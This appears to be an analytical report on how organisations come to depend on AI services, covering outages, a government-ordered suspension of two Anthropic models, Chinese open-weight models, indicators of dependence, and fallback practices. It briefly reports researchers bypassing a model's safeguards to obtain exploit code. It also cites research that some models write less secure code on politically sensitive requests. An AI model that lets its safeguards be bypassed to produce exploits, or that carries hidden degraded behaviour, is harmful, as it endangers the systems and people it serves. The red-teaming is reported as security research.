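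Anthropic is an obvious candidate because in May it had agreed to rent all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that belongs to Musk's company. Claude and Grok also failed within minutes of each other, so a shared cause is plausible, though neither company has confirmed one. The ChatGPT failure was probably separate, since it began more than an hour later and has its own explanation.

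Some users suggested another link, that people who had lost access to Claude and Grok switched to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The only evidence for this is the order of events, but suppliers that share nothing can still fail together this way. A backup plan that works for one firm can fail when every firm has the same plan. In the invented market above, if the companies with 30% and 20% both failed and all their customers switched to the third, its traffic would double within minutes.

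Anthropic's landlord in Memphis, SpaceX, is also its competitor. Musk has described the arrangement as a 180-day lease that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, and has said he might need the capacity back if computing power gets very scarce. He also reserved the right to reclaim it if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, presumes that Musk would decide what counts as harm, and calls this a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic. A company that used Claude and kept Grok as its backup could not have learned about the lease or its terms from its own contracts.

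In an earlier failure, on 23 July, a fault at one supplier disrupted several products at once. Some users of ChatGPT, Codex and OpenAI's programming interface had problems for nearly seven hours. OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the cause was a network maintenance failure at an infrastructure provider, which disrupted traffic in and out of one region. Service had begun to recover when the provider's automatic defences against cyberattacks caused a second wave of disruption.

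These outages are good evidence that many users can lose AI at the same time, but they lasted only hours, which is too short to show much about how many of those users could work without it. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that companies cannot judge how likely such failures are to recur while suppliers leave the causes unclear.

### The November outages were mostly a different problem

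In November 2026, Microsoft 365 went down, the US Federal Aviation Administration stopped every departure in the country for four hours, and the payroll company Workday, Chase bank and United Airlines also had failures. Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, lists the causes the organisations gave: a months-old fix, a router installation, a disaster-recovery test and a software bug. None reported an attack.

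None of those causes involves a failure of AI either. The outages show that people depend on cloud services and other shared software, as they did long before ChatGPT. Goldstein, a cybersecurity professor and former Pentagon official, sees an indirect connection to AI, arguing that company boards have spent 18 months rewarding their technology teams for adopting it quickly at the expense of keeping systems stable. He may be right about the incentives, but he does not show that they caused any of these failures, and an outage that began with a router installation could have happened in 2016.

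The November outages do matter for fallback capacity, because a fallback that runs on the same cloud as the AI protects against problems with the model but not with the cloud. If Tom's AI tool fails, Ruth can go back to her spreadsheets, but if she keeps them in Microsoft 365, an outage there could make them unavailable too.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, a government order removed two AI models that were working normally. Anthropic had released the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June as versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners, who used it to defend computer systems against attack.

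That Friday at 5:21 pm Eastern Time, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order setting up a voluntary system for vetting advanced models, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

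Americans also lost access to both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the directive took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

The directive gave no details of the security concern. It followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which supplies Anthropic with computing power. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including some from its competitors, could find the same vulnerabilities and produce the same demonstration.

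On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations, which Bove puts at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the model returned worldwide on 1 July, nearly three weeks after it became unavailable. Customers who bought it through the Amazon, Google or Microsoft clouds also had to wait for those services to restore it.

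When Fable 5 came back, Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also stopped more programming requests that were harmless, which then went to an older model, Opus 4.8. A customer who had tested Fable 5 thoroughly in its first three days would have needed to test it again.

The episode is weaker evidence of dependence than it may seem. Anthropic's statement mentioned "a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but the model was three days old, so hardly anyone can have come to need it. Nearly everyone could go back to Opus 4.8 or whatever else they had used on Monday.

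The episode is better evidence of exposure, meaning how easily someone else can cut off access. The US government could remove a leading model from customers on every continent within hours, without telling them why. It could have used the same legal route for an order covering all of Anthropic's models, and many customers would then have lost tools they had relied on for a year or more. A European company would have had no notice of such an order, while the Pentagon, with six months' notice, still needed about seven months to replace Claude.

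Concern about a complete cut-off should depend on how likely the US government is to order one. It would cost American companies a great deal of revenue and push their customers toward Chinese models, and the government reversed even the narrow order in under three weeks. But a government can use the threat of a cut-off without carrying it out. When the suspension ended, Anthropic promised the US government expanded early access to its most capable future models, along with staff and computing power for joint testing. Some of these commitments built on work the two were already doing together, so the suspension may not have been the only reason for them.

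### Why many European firms still buy American

Officials in Europe reacted with alarm. Three days after the order, the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) said that a foreign "kill switch" was no longer hypothetical, and called for Europe to develop its own advanced models and the computing power to run them. Marc Warner, who heads the British AI company Faculty, said that almost nobody had taken the possibility seriously before that weekend and that European companies had no alternative ready (Birchall, 2026, *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’*). France's Mistral, the best known of Europe's AI developers, trails its American rivals.

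Many firms nevertheless resisted buying local. The German software company SAP wrote in June that fully local infrastructure "may be neither feasible nor desirable", according to Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*. Volvo and Stellantis also raised concerns. In a survey by the cloud company CUDO Compute that Birchall cites, 43% said cost and performance outweighed sovereignty when they decided where to run AI, although 46% of UK organisations said geopolitical instability was pushing them to keep such work in the country.

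This resistance may be reasonable. A firm that could fall back on last month's model would lose little in a repeat of June, so it would be foolish to pay for a much weaker local product every day to avoid that loss. A bank or power company that could not function if every American model disappeared has a stronger reason to buy one. Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, thinks firms take sovereignty more seriously where they have valuable trade secrets to protect. He suggests this may be one reason the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, bought a stake in Mistral.

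Some large firms instead spread their risk by using models from several countries. Siemens uses the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen along with several American and European ones, and Renault works with Google, Microsoft, Mistral and DeepSeek. No single government can switch off all the models that either company uses. But a firm also depends on whoever controls the computers that run its models. If it hosted all of them on an American cloud, the US government would still have some control over its access to them.

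A cloud service sold under a local brand can still depend on a foreign supplier. In May, the French defence company Thales agreed with Google Cloud to offer a "sovereign cloud" in Germany, and Spain's Telefónica signed a similar deal. These deals may keep data in Europe and under European management. But if Washington ordered Google to stop serving them, the services would last only as long as they could run without Google's software updates, replacement parts and support.

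### Open-weight models as a way out

A company can protect itself against the kind of order that removed Fable 5 by downloading an open-weight model and running it on computers it controls. Many American companies have done this with Chinese models, though mainly because the models are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones.

In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint investigation of American companies' use of Chinese AI models. Airbnb told the committees that it runs customised versions of Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. One version helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. The food delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that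 each cost at least $5,000 to run. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports from the investigation that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over the previous year from the leading website for open models.

The two Republican chairmen fear a repeat of what happened with Huawei and ZTE, Chinese manufacturers of telephone network equipment. Congress was warned about the companies in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying their equipment because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

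#### Would removal take years?

Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the committees warned that removing the models would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. The chairmen are less definite in their foreword. They write that removal "takes years" when describing a general pattern in which foreign technology spreads before Washington reacts, with Huawei and ZTE as their first example. For AI models in particular, they write that replacement "can take months of work".

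The companies' own evidence also suggests that replacing a model can take months. DoorDash estimated that it would need up to six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, and said that it could move most of its other uses almost immediately. DoorDash had a reason to sound flexible, since congressional investigators were asking why it used Chinese technology. But its estimate is close to the time the Pentagon needed to replace Claude. Replacing a model requires no physical work on phone masts, unlike replacing phone network equipment.

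A stronger argument for "years" is that nobody knows where all the models are. Airbnb and DoorDash paid the Chinese developers nothing and had no contracts with them, so sales records would not show that they used the models. Developers can also modify a model, rename it and build it into other products, as Anysphere did. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US government commission, Luong (2026) counts more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen on the website Hugging Face. Many are probably experiments that hardly anyone uses, but somebody would have to find the ones that matter. Within months, a single company could probably remove a model it knew about, but removing Chinese models from the whole economy might well take years. The committees' three case studies can't show how long that would take, because all three companies could tell investigators which models they used.

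#### What the Chinese developers still control

If Alibaba closed tomorrow, Airbnb's assistant would keep answering guests, so Airbnb does not depend on Alibaba the way a Claude customer depends on Anthropic. Airbnb does depend on its American hosting company and, for improvements, on someone continuing to release better open models.

The supply of new models is less secure. The Chinese government has discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether to limit foreign access to the country's most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The House committees add that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. American replacements are weaker. In the ranking the committees consulted, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

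Chinese models may also carry risks that a buyer would not notice. Bot Mutiny mentions that the committees cited research in which some of these models wrote less secure code when the request touched on politically sensitive subjects. A company that runs such a model on its own servers controls access to it but still gets whatever behavior the developer trained into it.

For an American company, the nearer threat may come from the US government. The chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and high-risk uses in critical infrastructure. A downloaded model cannot disappear overnight like Fable 5, but a law can still force the company using it to stop. *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes industry experts who called the investigation politically driven and warned that it would raise American companies'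 costs. They have an interest in saying so, but the committees themselves found that low prices were one of the main reasons companies chose these models.

The protection a downloaded model gives therefore depends on how long it remains good enough for the task. Airbnb could probably summarise support calls with today's Qwen for years, because the calls will not get much harder. A bank that used an open model to look for weaknesses in its own software would be less protected, because attackers would soon have better models.

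## Signs that would show dependence is becoming hard to reverse

A bank would want some warning before it became unable to work without AI, whether it rents Claude or runs a downloaded copy of Qwen. The most widely available figures, on how many people use AI and for how long, do not give that warning.

### Why counting users is not enough

The share of UK undergraduates who use AI rose from 66% in 2024 to 92% in 2025 and 95% in 2026, according to surveys cited by Hossain and Nawmi (2026) in *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing*. They conclude that asking students whether they use AI now reveals very little, because nearly all of them say yes. The figure can barely rise further, however dependent students become, and it probably would not fall if they became less dependent, since a student who learned to write essays unaided might still use AI to proofread them.

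Hours of use can fall without any drop in dependence. If Tom's tool closed the books in one day instead of two, he would spend half as long using it but would know no more accounting.

Financial regulators have the same problem. The Financial Stability Board coordinates their work across borders. Its report *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) warns that public data on AI mostly concern adoption and may not match the weaknesses regulators worry about. One of the most frequently updated sources is a US Census Bureau survey, published every two weeks, on whether firms use AI to produce goods and services and whether they plan to within six months.

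Sienicki and Sienicki suggest asking whether people could take delegated work back in practice. A useful indicator has to track how much of the work people could still do without the AI, or how long it would take them to take it back. It should also change early, while the people who know the work are still around to teach it. A firm's output doesn't meet these requirements, because it can keep growing until the AI stops working.

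A good indicator must also be able to show that dependence is not forming. If a hospital tests its doctors without AI every year and their results have not changed after five years, that is good evidence that they have kept their skills. Adoption figures could provide evidence against dependence only if people stopped using AI.

### Seven indicators

Nobody has established how bad a reading has to be before dependence becomes hard to reverse, and Kulveit and colleagues list such thresholds as an open research question. The last column of the table therefore rests on judgement. Where an entry is "None known", some firm or regulator may still have collected figures.

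| Indicator | What to measure | Who could measure it | Latest reading | What would be alarming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided performance after AI use | Test results with the AI off, before adoption and at intervals afterwards | Hospitals, employers, universities | Mixed. Polish doctors' detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, but a Norwegian trial found no significant fall | A loss that remains after several weeks of practice without AI |
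| Loss of output on withdrawal | Work completed to an acceptable standard, over a period too long for people to wait out | Firms, researchers | Mixed and old. In Italy in 2023, developers' output fell by 6.4% in one study and did not change significantly in another | Essential work falls below the minimum that customers or patients need |
| Time and cost to switch supplier | Days and money spent before a replacement does the same work equally well | Firms, government buyers, regulators | About seven months at the Pentagon, at an unpublished cost | Switching takes longer than the organisation can manage without the system |
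| Staff able to do the task unaided | Number who pass a realistic test without AI | Employers, professional bodies | None known | Too few to run a minimum service, and no trainees to replace them |
| Overruling AI in consequential decisions | Share of the AI's wrong recommendations that people reject | Government agencies, banks, hospitals, auditors | None known | People catch a falling share of the mistakes |
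| Supplier concentration | Share of critical work that relies on the same model, cloud or country | Financial and competition regulators | In UK finance, the top three made up 44% of the model providers that firms named in 2024, up from 18% in 2022 | Most essential firms share one supplier, and its rivals could not take on the extra work |
| Decisions not to restrict a system | Cases where managers had a good reason to stop an AI system but kept it on because stopping would cost too much | Boards, regulators, accident investigators | None known | Repeated cases in essential services, especially after serious faults |

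Some of these signs appear earlier than others. The number of staff who can work unaided may start falling years before anything goes wrong. By the time managers leave a faulty system running because stopping it would be too disruptive, dependence has already formed.

The indicators can also move in opposite directions. For example, using several suppliers may let the Pentagon switch faster next time but leave fewer of its staff able to work without AI. Averaging all seven into one score could hide such changes.

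The rate at which people overrule AI is especially easy to misread. Suppose a benefits official reviews 1,000 recommendations a month, of which 100 are wrong, and she rejects 60 of those. She overrules the AI 6% of the time. A year later, a better model makes 20 mistakes per 1,000 recommendations, and she rejects 12. Her rate has dropped to 1.2%, although she still catches 60% of the mistakes. The rate could have fallen just as far with the old model if she had stopped paying attention.

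To tell these cases apart, the agency could mix in some recommendations it knows are wrong, count how many she rejects, and correct the rest before anyone loses a payment. It would also have to check that she has a real chance to intervene. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board* (2026) quotes an FSB warning that people may find it difficult or impossible to override or undo what AI agents do. If an agent acts before anyone can look, the agency can't tell from a low rate of overruling whether staff defer to it.

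Decisions not to restrict a system are the hardest to count, because managers rarely record that they kept an AI system running for lack of an alternative. A regulator could ask firms to record every serious proposal to suspend an AI system, what they decided and why. A decision to keep the system running might still be sensible if the fault was small. The record would be most useful if it included proposals that succeeded, since an organisation that regularly suspends its systems and copes is probably not very dependent on them.

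### An invented example: the insurer

An invented insurer has to settle 6,000 claims a week. AI reads the documents and proposes a payment, and staff approve it. Without AI, the same staff could settle 4,000 claims a week. Its fallback ratio, the share of its work that it could do without AI, is:

4,000 / 6,000 ≈ 0.67

For Tom's firm, the ratio was about 0.11.

The insurer can also hire temporary staff. Suppose that each week's new recruits can settle 500 claims a week between them. The time it takes to get back to 6,000 is then:

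(6,000 − 4,000) / 500 = 4 weeks

The insurer believes its customers would tolerate two weeks of growing delays before leaving in large numbers. It therefore could not reverse its dependence in time, even though it could do two-thirds of the work from the first day.

The disruption would continue after staff returned to the normal pace. Over the four weeks, they would settle 4,000, 4,500, 5,000 and 5,500 claims, leaving a backlog of 5,000. If recruits kept arriving at the same rate, staff would clear the backlog at the end of the ninth week.

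But if staff handled claims in the order they arrived, no customer would wait more than about six extra days. An insurer that set its limit on how long each customer waits, rather than on how long the delays keep growing, could reach the opposite conclusion from the same figures. It should choose the limit before it sees the result, because afterwards it will be tempted to pick one it passes.

If each week of recruitment added enough staff to settle another 500 claims a week, the insurer could meet its two-week limit only if its permanent staff could already settle 5,000 a week by hand, a ratio of 0.83. That is a better alarm level than a single figure for every firm, because it reflects how fast this insurer can hire and how long its customers will wait. Both the alarm level and the insurer's actual ratio change with the number of claims. If claims rose to 7,000 a week and the staff stayed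 the same, the actual ratio would fall to 0.57 and the reversal time would rise to six weeks.

The 500 is probably the least reliable number here. Martin (2026) reports in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* that in August Andrew Bailey, who chairs the FSB, urged financial firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms". If every insurer were competing for the same temporary staff, this insurer might add capacity for only 100 claims a week and need 20 weeks to recover. The 4,000 is also doubtful unless staff have recently worked without AI and someone has counted their output.

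### Questionnaires about dependence

Several questionnaires measure people's dependence on AI. In one of them, LLM-D12, people rate 12 statements about the chatbot they use most on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Six statements measure "instrumental dependency", which concerns tasks and decisions, and six measure "relationship dependency".

The statements mostly concern habits and feelings. *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model* (2026) gives examples such as feeling less confident about decisions without the chatbot, feeling more rewarded when completing tasks with it, and turning to it for decisions that one could make alone with some effort. Ruth could strongly agree with the last one because she can do the work herself. Tom can't, so he might truthfully disagree and get a lower score.

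The South Korean experiment on giving up AI shows the same problem with real scores. Oh and colleagues chose participants using the six instrumental items, which give a total score from 6 to 36. The undergraduate who doubted that she could code without ChatGPT scored 26, as did the English tutor, who had only needed to rearrange her schedule or work late. One may have been dependent and the other merely reliant, but the questionnaire did not distinguish between them.

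LLM-D12 scores also partly reflect how much people use AI. In *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026), people who used a chatbot several times a day had higher instrumental scores than those who used it less than daily. That could mean heavy users are more dependent, or that they agree more readily with statements about a tool they like.

Hossain and Nawmi developed a questionnaire that distinguishes students who hand over whole pieces of writing to AI, including the ideas and the argument, from those who delegate only surface work such as proofreading. This distinction matters for learning because the first group gets little practice. Hossain and Nawmi tested the questionnaire on 382 undergraduates at one American university and found that it works similarly for men and women and for students of different backgrounds. They found no earlier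 questionnaire of this kind that had passed an equally strict test, so group differences on the earlier ones may partly reflect how each group understands the questions.

But students were still reporting on themselves, and the Middlebury experiment showed how badly people can misjudge AI's effect on their own learning. *Who's in Charge?* rates conversations instead of using questionnaires. Its scale runs from users who function normally without AI to those who struggle and become distressed when it is unavailable. This is close to the definition of dependence used here, but a conversation includes only what the user happens to mention.

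Questionnaires are cheap to run and can help researchers decide whom to test. But a falling score would not by itself show that dependence is declining, because people may worry less about depending on AI as it becomes normal.

### Measuring human influence on society

The insurer's figures would not show whether people as a whole were losing influence, because every firm in a country could keep an excellent fallback while workers and voters still lost bargaining power. To measure this broader loss, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital, the share of major company decisions that AI mainly makes, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. In culture, they would track how much widely read and watched material comes mainly from AI. In politics, they would look at AI's role in courts, policymaking and security services,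 and at how complex laws have become.

Several of these signs could mislead. AI's share of GDP could stay small while dependence grew, because GDP measures what people pay for something, not how much they depend on it. If a firm replaced £200,000 of bookkeeping wages with a £10,000 subscription, the subscription would add little to AI's share, but the firm might no longer be able to pay its suppliers without it. Laws were also becoming more complicated long before chatbots, so their complexity does not show that AI has made them harder for people to understand.

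Counting the decisions made by AI is difficult because someone has to judge who made each one. A director who approves an AI system's investment plan after reading it for ten seconds has formally made the decision herself. Recording it as hers would hide the dependence that the statistics are meant to detect, but recording all such approvals as the AI's decisions may also include a director who spent a week checking the plan and agreed with it.

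Kulveit and colleagues accept that human influence is hard to measure because there is often no outside standard for comparison. They also ask how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces them, which most of their proposed metrics could not do alone. Their suggestion to watch how changes in one area affect another may be more useful. For example, a rise in AI companies' profits would be more worrying if their lobbying budgets also rose and governments then dropped rules that protected workers.

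### Five proxies for a government's capacity

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that governments which chase visible crises will neglect prevention, hand more decisions to AI and eventually lose the ability to challenge it. The paper proposes five signs of this:

- officials take longer and longer to decide compared with AI
- experts leave jobs in prevention sooner
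- institutions become less able to coordinate without AI
- people challenge AI recommendations less often
- policy drifts towards goals that nobody has endorsed

The first sign can worsen even if the officials remain as capable as before. If they take two days to decide and the AI takes one minute, the ratio of their decision time to the AI's is 2,880. If a new model takes one second, the ratio rises to 172,800.

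Expert turnover is more promising because it can change early and governments already keep staff records. But it measures years in a job, not ability. An analyst who had stayed for 15 years but spent the last ten approving AI reports would still improve the figure.

Sahoo recognises that challenges to AI can mislead in a way the benefits example does not cover. A government could publish a register of objections, appear to take each one seriously, and reject nearly all of them. People would see a high rate of challenges and conclude that they still had influence. Counting successful challenges would help, provided independent people decide which ones should have succeeded.

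The paper also offers a model in which government capacity passes a point of no return after 15 to 20 years. But it largely assumes that result. Its equation for capacity, *C*, is:

*C*(next year) = *C*(this year) × (1 − *δD* − *α*)

*D* is the share of decisions that officials delegate to AI, *δ* is the loss from delegation, and *α* is the loss from lack of practice, which applies only when officials do not use their capacity, *C*. Nothing in the equation can make *C* grow, so officials who took back every decision would still never regain the capacity they had lost.

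As historical support, Sahoo reports that US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, or from about 86% to 52% of total federal spending. These figures imply a total budget of about $175 billion, but the real one is in the trillions, so the percentages must be shares of a small set of programmes. Most of this period was also before ChatGPT's release. The fall in prevention spending may be a serious problem, but it does not show that any of the five signs detects dependence on AI.

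### What financial regulators monitor

In its list of indicators, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) suggests that regulators judge whether a bank could replace an AI service by estimating how much switching would cost and how long it would take. This is the closest thing to an official measure of reversibility. The FSB also suggests keeping registers of critical AI services and counting how many depend on the same supplier or on closely connected ones.

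When the FSB surveyed 28 authorities in early 2025, regulators were far from having such figures. Fewer than half collected data on AI every year, and none did so more often. A few asked how critical the AI services were, usually relying on firms' own assessments. There was little evidence that any examined in depth whether firms could replace those services. Most authorities planned to collect more data. The FSB (2026) has since proposed 12 practices to help financial firms adopt AI responsibly.

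According to surveys by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which the FSB considers among the richest public sources, third parties supplied 33% of AI uses in UK finance in 2024, up from 17% in 2022, but firms rated only about 16% of these as highly important to their business. That is fairly reassuring if the ratings are right. But a bank might rate a document-summarising tool as unimportant and discover only during an outage that its loan officers had stopped reading the originals.

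Inconsistent definitions also make dependence harder to measure. When banks adapt a model they got from someone else, some report it as a third party's and others as their own. The measured share of third-party models could therefore fall just because more banks reported adapted models as their own.

A supplier's importance also depends on how much the whole financial system relies on it. Research published by the European Central Bank in November found that institutions can share risks even when they use AI for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability*. If one bank uses a model to score loans and another uses the same model to detect fraud, separate supplier lists for each task might make both banks look safe by hiding their shared dependence.

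Even perfect data on suppliers would mostly show how easily a bank could replace one AI with another. The FSB suggests using public rankings of models' cost and performance to judge this, but two models with the same score can make different mistakes. To find out whether the bank could manage without AI, regulators would have to ask how many loan applications its staff could assess by hand, and occasionally watch them do it.

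### Early-warning statistics from ecology

Some ecologists try to predict when a lake or a fish population is about to collapse by measuring how quickly it recovers from small disturbances, because recovery should slow near a tipping point. The same idea could in principle apply to skills. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, suggest that methods similar to time-series forecasting might detect a loss of human control before the worst effects occur, though they think researchers must first formally define what they are looking for.

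Suppose a team's unaided performance sometimes drops below normal, perhaps after a holiday, and the gap closes at a rate *r* per week. If random disturbances continue, the correlation between one week's gap and the next is e^(−*r*), and the variance, which measures how widely performance fluctuates, is proportional to 1/*r*. If *r* falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the correlation rises from 0.61 to 0.90 and the variance becomes five times as large. Analysts could look for either change without knowing where the tipping point is.

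In Park and colleagues' model of skill loss, a warning sign is that small, temporary increases in delegation to AI take longer to fade. When everyone is fully competent and hardly anyone uses AI, such an increase fades at a rate proportional to 1 − *K*, where *K* is the AI's capability. If *K* rises from 0.90 to 0.95, the increase takes twice as long to fade. But most of the simulated people start out less than fully competent and already delegate some work, so they could become dependent without ever being near the state where this sign appears.

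The method also works only if conditions change slowly compared with the recovery it measures. On Park and colleagues' scale, AI's capability rose by about half in a single step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. If a lake's pollution rose by half overnight, the water could turn murky before anyone could measure the lake's recovery.

The lack of data is an even bigger obstacle. Estimating a correlation reliably takes dozens of measurements, and a regulator that surveys firms once a year would need decades to collect them. Weekly records of AI-assisted output would not solve this, because output could stay steady while unaided skill declined. Fluctuations can also grow for ordinary reasons, such as a new type of claim. And if skills fade smoothly, without a tipping point, the method might give no warning.

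An organisation can also create disturbances deliberately rather than wait for random ones. The insurer could turn off its AI for one team every quarter and record how many days the team took to reach an acceptable pace by hand. If the recovery time rose from two days to three and then to six, managers would have a warning they could understand without statistics.

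## What organisations can do to keep the ability to work without AI

If the insurer's recovery time rose from two days to six, the right response would depend on the cause. Practice would help staff whose skills had faded, but if half the experienced staff had left, the insurer would have to train replacements. A second AI supplier would solve neither problem, though it would help if the first went bankrupt.

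### Practising without AI: what happened in aviation

Airline pilots have faced this problem for decades. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit of the US aviation regulator by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, cites an estimate that pilots use automation for 90% of flight time. *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), advice from RASG-PA, an aviation safety group for the Americas, reports that pilots at three large airlines flew by hand for less than five minutes per flight on average. Regulators do not want pilots to give up automation, because it has helped make flying much safer, but pilots have to take over at once if the autopilot disconnects.

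The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first urged airlines to promote manual flying in January 2013. Later that year it issued a rule on training, but airlines had until 2019 to comply. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) encourages pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand from time to time. Captains decide when, based on weather, traffic and fatigue. The FAA advises airlines against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless they have scientific evidence for them. By that standard, it is too early to set a rule such as doing 20% of one's work without AI.

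The European regulator is more cautious about practising with passengers on board. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) advises airlines to assess carefully when pilots may do so, but none of its recommendations are mandatory.

It is unclear whether pilots' skills improved. Three years after the first alert, the auditors found that the FAA had not established whether airlines had increased manual flying. In 2020, the FAA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* proposed a survey of how airlines had responded to the second alert.

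Before either alert, Gillen (2010) asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic manoeuvres without automation. The pilots believed they were still highly skilled, but their performance on all five was below the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) also describes problems, including at one airline where 25% to 30% of pilots used a lot of rudder after disconnecting the autopilot. The two studies measured different things, so they can't show whether skills improved or declined between 2010 and 2025.

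Many pilots also had little chance to practise. IATA, the airlines' trade association, surveyed 5,650 pilots for its *Aircraft Handling and Manual Flying Skills Report* (2020), and only 36% said their airline supported manual flying without limitations. Some avoided it because managers used recorded flight data to punish pilots for deviations. In 2025, Halldale reported the same fear of punishment from a survey of just over 20 airlines, along with a comment that less experienced pilots practise less than experienced ones. IATA recommends that airlines keep monitoring the data but stop punishing people for what it shows.

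There is better evidence that practice works when people do it. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, had 126 randomly selected pilots fly an approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who land less often, did worse than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance better than total experience. The two groups may have differed in other ways, since pilots were not randomly assigned to routes. RASG-PA also cites a 2011 master's thesis in which pilots regained up to 75% of their proficiency after as little as five minutes of practice.

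Pilots may find it easier to keep their manual flying skills than their mental ones. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a simulator study of 16 airline pilots, who could mostly still control the aircraft by hand but had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position. *Cognitive Skill Degradation*, a study of 24 pilots, suggests that knowledge of how the automatic systems interact fades more easily than other knowledge. Pilots need that knowledge to notice when the automation is going wrong. This finding is tentative because the study compared groups of only eight.

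Ruth would therefore learn little from retyping entries that the AI had already worked out. She should take a month's raw invoices, decide how to treat the awkward ones, and only then look at the AI's answers. Her manager should use any mistakes she makes to plan her next practice session and leave them out of her appraisal.

Practice at working without AI is easy to cut because nothing goes wrong at first. A firm with a profit margin of 3% that spends 0.5% of its revenue on practice gives up a sixth of its profit, and competitors that skip it can undercut the firm for years before an outage harms them. Large customers could change this by asking suppliers for proof that they can work without AI. A professional body could also require all its members to practise, so that none would lose business by doing it.

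### Switching AI off on purpose

Practice keeps individuals skilled, while a drill tests whether the organisation around them can still work without AI. In a drill, a team loses all its AI tools and has to meet its usual deadlines. Ruth might do well in practice every quarter and still fail in a drill, because suppliers now send invoices in a format that only the tool can read.

Netflix deliberately shuts down some of its servers during working hours so that its engineers build services that can survive the loss. A similar drill for people would reduce output, though perhaps by less than managers fear. If a tenth of the insurer's staff worked without AI for one week each quarter, they would settle 400 claims in each of those weeks instead of 600. The insurer would settle 800 fewer claims a year out of 312,000, a drop of about 0.26%. However, each employee would have a drill only once every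 two and a half years, so the insurer might want to run twice as many drills.

A small drill can make an organisation look better prepared than it is, because the team without AI can ask for help from colleagues who would also lose their tools in a real outage. A drill also has to last long enough that the team can't just put off its work until the AI returns. The insurer could start with short, announced drills, then run longer ones without warning at busy times.

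### Using several suppliers

A firm that can send its work to several AI suppliers is less exposed if any one of them fails, goes bankrupt or raises its prices. To be able to switch, the firm needs more than a contract with a second supplier. Slater-Robins (2026), in *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?*, lists prompts, configurations and outside services among the things a firm may now have to recover after a failure. The firm should keep its own copies of its prompts and data, in formats that other suppliers' systems can read.

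It also needs a set of tests. Tom's firm could save 500 past invoices, including the strangest ones, with the correct entries for each. When a supplier fails, the firm can run these through the replacement model and see within hours where it goes wrong. Without the tests, staff would discover the new model's mistakes one at a time in the real accounts. The firm should run the tests on its backup every few months, because suppliers change their models and a prompt that works well with one model may work badly with another.

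The firm pays to build and maintain a second connection, and may lose a discount by splitting its purchases between suppliers. If it uses only features that every supplier offers, it also gives up whatever its main supplier does best.

Executives may underestimate how hard it is to switch AI suppliers. *Nearly 3 in 4 enterprises say losing AI vendors would disrupt core* (Flanigan, 2026) reports a survey of 542 US executives and other decision-makers whose organisations pay for AI. Of these, 89% thought they could change supplier within four weeks. Two-thirds had already tried to move between AI platforms, and 58% of those said the move had failed or taken much more effort than expected. So about 38% of all respondents had experienced a difficult move, and at least 27% had done so and still thought they could change supplier within four weeks. They could be right, because a move can take more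 effort than expected and still be finished in that time. Zapier, which published the survey, sells software for switching between AI models, so it gains if readers worry about this.

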